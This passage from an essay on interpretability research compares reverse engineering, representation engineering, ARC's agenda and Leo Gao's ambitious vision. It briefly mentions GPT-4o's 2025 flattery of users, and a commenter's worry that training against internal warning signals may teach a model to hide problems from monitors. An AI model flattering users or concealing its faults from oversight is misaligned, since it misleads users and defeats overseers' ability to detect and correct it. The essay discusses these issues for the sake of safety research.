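Hendrycks and Hiscott think reverse engineering is the wrong goal. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A shorter explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

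Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with a list of disappointing results. In one, DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the parts they found performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to control the model.

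Their argument is strongest against the hope of a complete explanation that fits in someone's head, and weaker against toy-model research in general. Studying simple systems can help people find the right high-level description. For example, meteorologists use equations for the flow of air and heat that physicists first worked out in much simpler settings. An explanation of one behaviour also doesn't have to compress the whole model.

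### The ambitious programme

ARC, by contrast, concludes from the field's limited success that ambitious researchers have spent too little time on "fully understanding slightly complex models" compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Language models can easily do the tasks that *AlgZoo*'s tiny networks perform, so ARC considers fully understanding those networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. In ARC's view, researchers have not yet finished studying even the models that are easiest to study.

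This is a good argument against expecting to explain a whole language model soon, but it doesn't apply to Nanda's team, which no longer has that goal. ARC's own aim also differs from the usual one. It wants algorithms that can produce estimates from a network's structure, whether or not a person can understand those algorithms.

Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presents as a personal view. He compares behavioural tests to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. He also argues that future AI may be very different from current models, and that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

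Gao also disputes the idea that only practical tasks give researchers useful feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's activations with the values the explanation predicts and measuring how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so there is plenty of room for measurable progress. Gao hopes researchers will first build an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and then use what they learn to build one that matches GPT-2.

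In the discussion of Gao's post, one commenter said that people could never fully understand an AI model, because the world is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and no person could hold it all in mind. A researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model to answer even one question with certainty. The commenter had once hoped for good approximate arguments instead, but had become less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that lower the right answer's score. Both occur in language models but not in the modular addition network.

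### What would settle the dispute over effort?

So far, practical results favour simpler methods for urgent problems. Potts, who is optimistic about interpretability, could not name a case where it had meaningfully helped make AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix the problem.

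Potts still thinks that someone responsible for a model's safety today should invest in interpretability, while relying mainly on hostile testing by large teams of people and AI systems until such tests begin to fail. Potts would also like the field to study more problems that people care about, alongside deeper theoretical work.

Another commenter on Gao's post gave a reason to expect simple methods to fail eventually. Many of these methods look for a warning signal inside the model, and training the model to avoid the signal may only teach it to hide the problem. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause. The same commenter would call a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. People who expect dangerous AI much sooner, or who doubt that AI can do most of this research, have good reason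 to set a stricter standard.
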